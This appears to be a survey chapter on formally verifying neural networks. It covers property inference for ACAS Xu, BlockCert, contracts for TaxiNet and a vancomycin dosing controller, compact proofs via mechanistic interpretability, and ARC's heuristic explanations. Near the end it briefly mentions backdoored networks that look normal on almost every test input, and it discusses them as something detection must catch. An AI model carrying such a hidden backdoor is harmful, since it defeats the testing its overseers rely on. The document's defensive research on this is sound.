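In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues looked for interfaces automatically. They ran an ACAS Xu network on 384,221 inputs and recorded which ReLUs were active. A learning algorithm then searched each layer for a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that predicted the advisory "clear of conflict".

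One specification required "clear of conflict" for certain intruders between 36,000 and 60,760 feet away. All 195 training inputs in this region that received the advisory fitted a pattern in the fifth hidden layer. The verifier Reluplex could not prove that this pattern always led to "clear of conflict", so the researchers strengthened it until it fixed the phases of 48 of the layer's 50 ReLUs. Reluplex then took five minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern implies the advisory and two minutes to prove that every input in the region fits it. A direct proof took 31 minutes.

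For two other specifications, no single pattern covered either whole region. The best one fitted 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs in one region and 256 of 441 in the other. The researchers had to divide the rest of each region into many smaller queries and run them in parallel. This still helped, since the longest query for the larger region took 2 hours and 10 minutes, while a direct proof had timed out after 12 hours.

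The split made the proofs faster but hardly more readable. An engineer judging the interface would see a list of 48 ReLUs, each marked active or inactive. The same study also produced statements about the network's inputs that experts could judge. According to one, when the intruder is about 48,600 feet directly behind on a particular heading, neither aircraft's speed affects the advisory. The experts confirmed that this property of the network was valid and new to them.

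A trained network may have no natural dividing points. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN analyse a fixed model, and that their developers have not focused on whether the model can be split into modules that preserve its meaning.

### BlockCert

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are divided into blocks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The blocks then update these lists one after another. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies each block separately.

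For each block, BlockCert produces a replacement and a certificate. The certificate records how far the replacement's outputs differ from the original's on a set of prompts, along with hashes, which are short fingerprints that reveal any later change to the files. A block of a larger model usually passes if it meets two conditions:

- The replacement's output is within 0.01 of the original's for at least 94% of the tokens.
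- At least 90% of the model's total prediction error comes from tokens whose own error changes by no more than 0.001.

Andric acknowledges that these certificates cover only the prompts on which the model was run. For TinyLlama, a language model with 22 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters, these were four ordinary prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251. Anyone can rerun the comparison and confirm the numbers. But the certificates establish only a test result, whereas a certificate for an UNSAT answer covers every allowed input.

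The replacements are also no simpler than the originals. In these experiments they have the same structure and copy the same weights, so the only differences come from numerical details of the two programs. The close agreement shows that the copying worked, but it doesn't make a block easier to understand.

### How errors accumulate

BlockCert also includes a theorem about the whole model, which Andric proved in Lean. It assumes that each replacement block differs from the original by at most ε for every possible input, and that each block has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the block can magnify a difference between two inputs.

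When an error reaches a block, the block can multiply it by at most L, and the replacement adds an error of its own:

new error ≤ L × old error + ε

Each block's error is therefore multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. With n blocks, the total is at most

ε₁·L₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + ε₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + … + εₙ.

Suppose ten blocks each have an error of 0.01 and a constant of 2. The bound grows from 0.01 to 0.03, then 0.07, and reaches 10.23 after the tenth block. The first block's error accounts for 5.12 of that total. Such a bound is useless if the outputs that matter differ by only a few units. With a constant of 1, the total would be 0.1, and with a constant of 1/2 it would be less than 0.02.

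The constants for real transformers are far larger than 2. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists, they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. A model consisting of only these five blocks would have a bound of about 6 × 10¹⁸, while the largest difference observed in the full model was about 2. The theorem's assumptions are also unproved for TinyLlama, because the errors were measured on only a few prompts and parts of the constants hold only within a small region.

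Another of Andric's experiments shows how pessimistic the bound is. Scaling part of one block to a third of its strength changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final result by up to 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change about tenfold. If each had a constant of 100,000, the theorem would allow a factor of 10³⁰. To reach that factor, every block would have to receive the error in the direction it stretches most. The bound has to allow for this case because the interface records only the size of the error, not its direction.

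### Aircraft that steer by camera

Contracts are easier to state when the component is a whole network inside a larger system, because engineers have already chosen what passes between the components. For instance, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right.

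Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, wanted to prove that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. They used assume-guarantee reasoning, a form of proof by contracts with two steps:

1. Prove that the controller and the aircraft are safe if the estimates satisfy some assumption.
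2. Prove that the camera and the network satisfy that assumption.

They generated the assumption automatically. Their program allowed the estimates to take any value, worked backwards from the unsafe positions to find which estimates could lead there, and ruled out only those. This gives the weakest possible assumption, so the network has to be only as accurate as safety requires.

Some of the resulting conditions make sense to a person. One covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees further right. It allows the network to wrongly report either that the aircraft is near the line or that it is pointing roughly straight ahead, but not both. The controller still turns left after either mistake alone, but after both it would go straight and the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Boeing has used these conditions to help work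 out its requirements for the network.

The assumptions can also be much smaller than the systems they protect. With three ranges for distance and three for angle, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and an assumption about the estimates alone had 7. With 101 ranges for distance, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301.

The second step has no proof. A proof would require a mathematical model of every image the camera might take in any light or weather, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. They propose a monitor that watches the estimates during operation and stops the system if they violate the assumption. The aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, so the monitor has to use the stricter assumption, which concerns only the estimates. In their model, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the aircraft kept taxiing, but it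 rose more slowly when the network was more accurate. The safety guarantee therefore depends on having a safe way to stop or hand over control.

Other researchers test this link on data instead. A perception contract specifies which estimates the network may produce for each true state of a vehicle. People can prove that all these estimates are safe, but they only test whether the network produces only those estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, built a related safeguard for cruise control. It infers which true states are possible from each estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. The safeguard prevented failure in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system became unsafe. They suggest that the other 12 failures occurred because the contract they learned from data did not always match the network's behaviour.

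In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the network with its measured error rates. TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's angle correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones, so they analysed the two conditions separately. If the aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting in a good position, its chance of leaving the safe area within 40 time steps was at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave a bound of 31%, far above the bound for bright light and far below the one for the dark.

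They also give a rule for longer journeys. If each stage fails with probability at most ε and otherwise ends in a condition from which the next can start, then the probability of a failure anywhere in k stages is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 1%, that is about 10% for ten stages and 63% for a hundred. These probabilities grow much more slowly than BlockCert's error bound, but they are only as reliable as the images used to measure them.

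### Vancomycert

When a network's inputs are a few measurements instead of an image, both steps can have proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes the general form. Proof-carrying code is an older idea, in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check. Komendantskaya extends it to programs that contain neural networks, using the same three parts as the proof about the car in the crosswind.

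In Komendantskaya's example, one car follows another. If the following car closes the gap at speed v and brakes with deceleration B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. The contract requires the network to brake with deceleration at least B whenever the gap is larger than this distance. The rest of the proof involves ordinary equations of motion, not the network's weights.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a controller that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours, a network with 192 hidden ReLUs computes a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long treatment lasts.

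The network's contract requires that the current concentration plus the highest concentration the new dose would cause by itself not exceed the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the patient is at 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak. In the model of the body that Sirman and colleagues use, this peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear and the verifier Marabou can check it for every allowed combination of the five inputs.

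The proof about the patient is also easy to follow:

- Before the first dose takes effect, the controller has added nothing to the concentration.
- The interval between doses is long enough for each dose to reach its peak before the next one, so the contribution of earlier doses only falls after a new dose.
- The new dose adds no more than the room left below the limit, so the total stays within the limit until the following dose.
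- The same argument then applies to the following dose, and to every dose after it.

Sirman and colleagues wrote this argument in the proof assistant Rocq, which checked it. The proof covers patients who absorb and eliminate the drug at different rates. For a patient with new rates, only the Marabou queries have to run again.

Because the argument is readable, a person can also find a gap in what it proves. The theorem defines the total concentration as the sum of the contributions from the controller's doses. This leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The theorem therefore bounds the whole concentration only for patients who start with no drug in their blood. The omission looks easy to fix, because the same argument would cover an initial amount that is already declining. Rocq could not detect the gap, because the proof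 is correct for the definition it was given.

The guarantee is also one-sided, because a network that always gave a negligible dose would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on synthetic data to demonstrate the method and did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

The link between Marabou and Rocq lacks a certificate. Vehicle, the specification language that connects them, passes Marabou's answer to Rocq as an axiom, so Rocq would accept the theorem about the patient even if Marabou wrongly answered UNSAT. Isac and colleagues have shown how Marabou can produce certificates, but Vehicle does not yet pass them on. Sirman and colleagues hope to solve this by defining a certificate language inside a proof assistant. A solution would be useful beyond Rocq, since *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive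 Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) presents Vehicle as a common interface between network verifiers and proof assistants.

Marabou's inability to handle strict inequalities also complicated the contract. Sirman and colleagues had to replace its single condition with two. One covers concentrations up to 99% of the limit. The other requires any dose given above that concentration to be smaller than a tiny amount, which they treat as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two conditions are sufficient, but anyone who checks the actual specification must understand more than the one-sentence contract.

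### When contracts help a reader

Vancomycert comes close to the standard of an outline survey, because people can understand what its main lemmas mean. A doctor could discuss the network's contract without knowing what a ReLU is. The contract is also nontrivial, since this network could easily have failed to satisfy it. But almost all the difficult calculation about the 192 ReLUs is still hidden in one Marabou query, so the outline shows why the patient is safe if the contract holds, but not why the network satisfies it.

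Its interface has an advantage over BlockCert's that grows with the number of steps. Each dose starts and ends with the concentration below the limit, so the same contract applies to the next dose with no loss, and people can chain it indefinitely. When each step instead adds an error that later steps magnify, even ten components may be too many.

More components also mean more work for the reader, who has to compare every guarantee with the assumption that depends on it, including the units and ranges. This is manageable for a controller and a patient, or for a camera system and an aircraft. It would be tedious for the 22 blocks of TinyLlama even if every block had a valid contract, and the reader could not understand the comparisons if the interfaces were lists of unexplained numbers.

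Contracts also show which assumptions still need evidence. In the TaxiNet proof, a reader can understand why the controller is safe and see that the remaining doubt concerns the camera and the network. This helps an engineer decide what to test, but a system with an unproved assumption does not have a complete formal guarantee, however readable the other parts are.

Contracts can reduce the work engineers must do after updating a system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a new version of a component can replace the old one without a new proof of the whole system, if it satisfies the same contracts. This answers De Millo and colleagues' objection about changing programs better than a certificate for one fixed network can. If Sirman and colleagues retrained their network, they would have to run Marabou again, but the argument about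 doses and peaks would stay the same.

Metres, degrees and drug concentrations work well in contracts between components because people already used them to design the systems. The quantities that pass between the layers of a trained network are learned in training, so writing a readable contract there requires finding out what they represent.

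## Proofs built on how the network works

Mechanistic interpretability tries to discover how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers search a network's weights and internal values for an algorithm that a person could follow. Such an algorithm can shorten a proof considerably, because many inputs that a verifier would otherwise treat separately may turn out to be the same case. A compact proof uses this knowledge to avoid checking every input.

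### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method on transformers that find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. It gives a score to each of the 64 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, using less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

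The guarantees for these networks differ from the UNSAT answers in earlier sections because each states a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, such as "the network is right on at least 95% of sequences". Such a guarantee can be true of a network that makes some mistakes. The computation behind it also identifies groups of sequences on which the network is always right, and for those groups it amounts to the same kind of guarantee as an UNSAT answer.

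A transformer uses a step called attention to decide how much each part of the input should influence the output. Here it gives each of the four numbers a positive weight, and the four weights add up to 1. Gross and colleagues found that the networks work in two steps:

- They attend to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4.
- They copy what they attend to. Each number contributes to all 64 scores in proportion to its weight, and it contributes most to its own score.

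For the sequence 20, 23, 22, 20, this rule puts about 75% of the weight on 23, about 22% on 22, and about 2% on each 20. The score for 23 is therefore the highest.

The description is not perfect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the scores also have small effects. A proof has to account for all of these.

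### How understanding removes cases

The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest of four numbers is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are 10 and 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right when the other two are both 10 and when they are both 30, whatever the order, then it is also right with one of each, because mixing two distracting numbers is never worse than using only the more distracting one.

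The computation can therefore test one distracting number at a time. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are smaller than 50. There are 50 candidates for these smaller numbers, and each needs one test. If 45 pass, each of the two smaller numbers can be any of those 45, and the number 50 can be in any of the first three positions. The 50 tests then certify 3 × 45 × 45 = 6,075 sequences. Over all sequences, the proof needs about 180,000 tests.

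This proof is called cubic because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy partly because the proof assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of checking every order.

To go further, a proof must use the fact that larger numbers get much more attention. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending fully to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. A smaller number with full attention could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. If it is 1 below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention as the largest and could still favour a wrong answer by about 13 points. If it is 4 below, that falls to about 0.3 points, and it hardly matters which number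 it is.

The sub-cubic proofs therefore use a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5. If all the smaller numbers in a sequence are at least that far below the largest, the proof assumes the worst case for them instead of testing each one. It counts sequences with a closer number as wrong, even though the network answers most of them correctly. In the network studied most closely, about 6.9% of sequences are counted as wrong for this reason.

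Most of the remaining loss comes from taking the worst case of each part separately. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to a score when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The two cancel out, but a proof that uses the worst case of each would subtract 20 from the score. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the average accuracy they can prove drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

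Another shortcut approximates the table of attention strengths, which has 64 × 64 entries, one for each pair of a last number and a number it might attend to. The last number makes little difference, so each entry is close to a row value times a column value. The proof can replace the 4,096 entries with 128 values and a bound on the error.

Gross and colleagues combined such shortcuts into 102 proof strategies. The table shows the average results for some of them.

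| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The savings are larger for longer sequences. Checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%.

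### What a person reads

Each of these proofs has two parts. The first is a written mathematical argument that a certain computation never overestimates a network's accuracy. The second is a record of running that computation on a particular network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the record because it is much longer than the argument.

A person surveys the written argument and leaves the computation to a machine. Even the sub-cubic computation has about two million operations, which would take a person 73 working days at one operation per second, and the cubic one would take more than four years. "Compact" therefore means short compared with checking every input, and a compact proof can still be too long for a person to read.

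The written argument applies to any network of this design, whatever its weights, so a person has to read it only once to check it for all 151 networks. A later version needs only a new run of the computation. The argument doesn't assume that the network attends to larger numbers. If a retrained network worked in some other way, the computation might return a low figure, or even zero, but not a false one. Researchers can use the mechanism they discovered to choose shortcuts that will lose little accuracy.

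These proofs also come close to an outline survey. "Larger numbers get more attention" and "the network copies what it attends to" are meaningful statements about the inside of a network, and a person could have doubted either one. The second is false for the smallest numbers. But the written arguments are much harder to follow than these statements suggest. They contain pages of algebra about which sequences are worst, and some of the sub-cubic arguments are only sketched. They also treat computer arithmetic as exact, and the reader has to trust that the program performs the computation the argument describes.

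### Measuring what is left unexplained

Gross and colleagues wanted to measure how much understanding each proof uses. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right.

Checking every input uses no understanding of how the network works. There are 64⁴ sequences with 64 scores each, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, values. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network consists of separate parts for attention, copying and the direct connection. Each part has a table of 64 × 64 entries, for a total of 12,288, and the effects of position add a few hundred more, which brings the count to 2¹⁴ when rounded to a power of two. Treating the attention table as a multiplication table removes most of its entries from the count.

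In these experiments, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts of the proofs that Gross and colleagues could not shorten dealt with parts of the network they did not fully understand. For example, they knew that the network copies the number it attends to, but not how its weights do this so compactly. Every proof therefore still had to calculate the whole copying table.

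Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees overall, because each simplification discards some detail of the network. More accurate simplifications lose less. For some proof strategies of equal length, the proved accuracy was higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a true multiplication table. A good bound is therefore evidence that researchers have described the network correctly as well as briefly.

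### Why small errors ruin the bound

The multiplication table accounts for the main pattern in the attention strengths but leaves a small error. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this error changes the difference between any two attention strengths by less than 1.85. The attention strengths for neighbouring numbers such as 22 and 23 differ by about 7, so the error rarely matters.

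The difficulty is proving that the error is small. The error is the product of four matrices (tables of numbers) that look like random noise. Multiplying them out would reveal its true size, but the proof is meant to avoid that calculation. Without it, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the errors in each matrix combine with those in the next in the most harmful way.

If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their total is usually around 10, but the worst possible total is 100. This gap between the usual and the worst result grows with each matrix the errors pass through, much as BlockCert's error bound grows from block to block.

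Here, a simple bound based on the overall size of each matrix gives 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the true maximum. The difference in attention between 0 and 63 is only about 440, so a proof with this bound could not show that the network prefers larger numbers. A more careful method that takes similar computation gives 97. With an error that large, the proof can rely on the attention only when numbers are at least about 14 apart, which is why the last strategy in the table proves an accuracy of only 31.6%. Using more computation lowers the bound to 5.7 and raises the proved accuracy to 67.5%.

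Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't accumulate. This would seriously limit compact proofs. People could understand everything important about how a network works and still be unable to prove much about it, because the unimportant parts might in principle have any effect.

### Rearrangements and remainders

Later studies applied the method to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as performing both, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

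Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks represent a rearrangement by the way it moves a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In an ideal version of this algorithm, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. If the ideal network is right for one input, it is therefore right for all 14,400. The proof has four steps:

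1. Construct the ideal network that is closest to the real one.
2. Run it on one input to find how far the correct answer's score is ahead of every other score.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this limit is smaller than the lead. The real network must be right on all of these.

The computation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and proved nothing for about half. On closer examination, Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the networks did not follow the algorithm the team had described. The average accuracy proved for the other 55 was 91.7%.

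Other researchers had already proposed explanations of such networks, and one team had supported its explanation with experiments that altered the networks' internal values. A proof based on that explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the explanation left out too much, but they warned against treating a failed proof as strong evidence that an explanation is wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices and someone else might make better ones.

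Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what goes into and comes out of the network's 512 ReLUs, but not how they turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the ReLUs approximate the area under a curve. Each one contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and the total is close to this integral:

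∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ. The inputs are a and b, c is a candidate answer, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right side is largest when c and a + b differ by a multiple of 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far a rectangle of a given width can differ from the area under the curve. Adding up the bounds for all the rectangles takes one pass through the ReLUs, and the total holds for every a, b and c.

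For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, which they had no quick way to prove. Their result covers only the ReLU layer and does not give a minimum accuracy for the whole network.

### Larger language models

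In all these studies, people had to discover the mechanism and write a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the internal values of the first as combinations of "features", using one list of features for all layers. People can label many of these features, for example as a type of word or a key object in a sentence. A proof could then go through the network layer by layer and show how the features in each layer produce those in the next.

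The largest model in the main experiments was TinyStories-33M, which writes simple stories. It has about 33 million parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as the networks that find the largest number. The researchers obtained useful bounds for single layers of ordinary hidden units but not for the whole model. Later layers again magnify the errors from earlier ones, and the total error becomes so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning it would be true of any network.

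Part of the error comes from features that affect the same hidden unit. A proof is simpler if one feature dominates each unit, but in ordinary crosscoders the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to avoid these overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share to 80%, but also increased the error in describing the model's internal values by about 20%. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit could then preserve about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% before. This makes the mechanism easier to analyse, but it has not yet led to a proof about the whole model.

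The intended guarantee would also be weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the model's average performance on its training data, which anyone can measure exactly by running the model on that data. The proof would mainly show how well people understand the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of whether an explanation is both accurate and simple.

Other researchers prove results about larger models by limiting which inputs the proof covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents guarantees about attention in pretrained transformers. One such guarantee is that a particular attention component keeps attending to the same few words when the input changes slightly. This could serve as a readable lemma, but it would hold only for inputs close to the original one, and a separate argument would have to connect it to the model's output.

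### Starting from an existing proof

Debangshu Banerjee, Avaljot Singh and Gagandeep Singh worked in the opposite direction in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They started with local robustness proofs that a verifier had found and looked for parts that people could understand.

Such a proof gives a range for each unit in the last hidden layer, which Banerjee and colleagues call a proof feature. A network may have hundreds of these features, but a small subset is often enough to prove the result. Their method searches for such a subset, ranks the features by importance and shows which parts of the input image each one responds to.

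Proofs for networks trained in the standard way relied more on spurious features, which are parts of the image with no sensible connection to its label. Training networks to be provably robust removed many of these features but also some meaningful ones. The best results came from combining this training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes.

These pictures help a reader judge whether the guarantee is a good reason to trust the network. A proof that a label stays the same for all nearby images can be correct even if the network bases the label on the background. An engineer who saw this would have reason to expect mistakes on photographs with different backgrounds, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The pictures don't help a reader check the proof, because the ranges still come from a long calculation.

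### The case for giving up proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside Gross and colleagues' paper, gives two related reasons.

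First, a proof must allow for every interaction between the parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Second, proving that something has no hidden pattern is very hard. About a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros, as one would expect if the digits were random, but nobody has proved that this continues forever. A large network may contain many accidental cancellations that are hard to prove for the same reason.

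ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and each fails on 1% of inputs. If nothing else is known, both could fail on the same inputs, so a proof can only show that they fail together on at most 1% of inputs. A heuristic explanation treats the failures as independent and estimates 0.01%. If someone later finds a common cause, the estimate changes.

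For the networks that find the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation based roughly on the cubic proof. It estimates the errors for which the proof assumes the worst case. The resulting estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate needs some test of whether the explanation behind it is good. ARC's test, surprise accounting, uses bits, the standard unit of information. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and an event that was certain has none. The score has two parts, and lower totals are better:

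total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences that people must accept as part of the explanation, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second measures how unexpected the behaviour still is, and corresponds to how weak a bound is.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

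Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 "true" results have a surprise of 256 bits. Someone may notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs. This explanation adds 1 bit to the total, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

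The bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half. It has an OR gate wherever the top has an AND gate, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. The 15 coincidences among the NOT gates, the 7 among the AND and OR gates, and the final OR gate together account for 23 bits. Since one half must always be true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise remaining | Total |
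|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106 bits | 107 bits |
| The two halves are opposites | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation is also a proof, and a person can survey it. The second is not a proof, because an ordinary OR gate can output "false", but it still gets credit in the score for explaining something. If nobody could find any pattern in a circuit, ARC would accept a longer explanation, or even a table of all the answers, as the best available.

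For real networks, ARC hopes to find explanations automatically. A computer would start with a general explanation that has many adjustable numbers and tune them to reduce the total surprise. It would do this while the network is training, so that the explanation could also account for patterns that training introduces, including deliberate backdoors.

### What is lost without proof

Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation gives the owner no guarantee. In the example of the two safeguards, the estimate would be 100 times too low if both always failed on the same inputs. A certificate checker can reject an invalid proof, but no similar program can confirm that people have found every important pattern. A low surprise score shows that an explanation accounts well for the behaviour it describes, but doesn't rule out other behaviour.

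This matters most when someone has a reason to hide a pattern. Murray's altered image networks looked normal on almost every test image, and anyone who assumed rounding errors were small and random would have missed the problem. A sound proof about the actual program could not have relied on that assumption.

ARC's position is more persuasive for systems so large that testing is the only alternative. A careful estimate of a rare failure may be more useful than a bound of 0%, as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee. Gross and colleagues also suggest typical-case estimates as one way around the errors that ruin their bounds. There is little reason to accept an estimate for a small controller such as an ACAS Xu network, because verifiers can settle the question completely.

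Results so far are modest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. On small transformers, methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces.

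In 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, as a challenge for people who want to explain networks fully. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network without fully explaining it.
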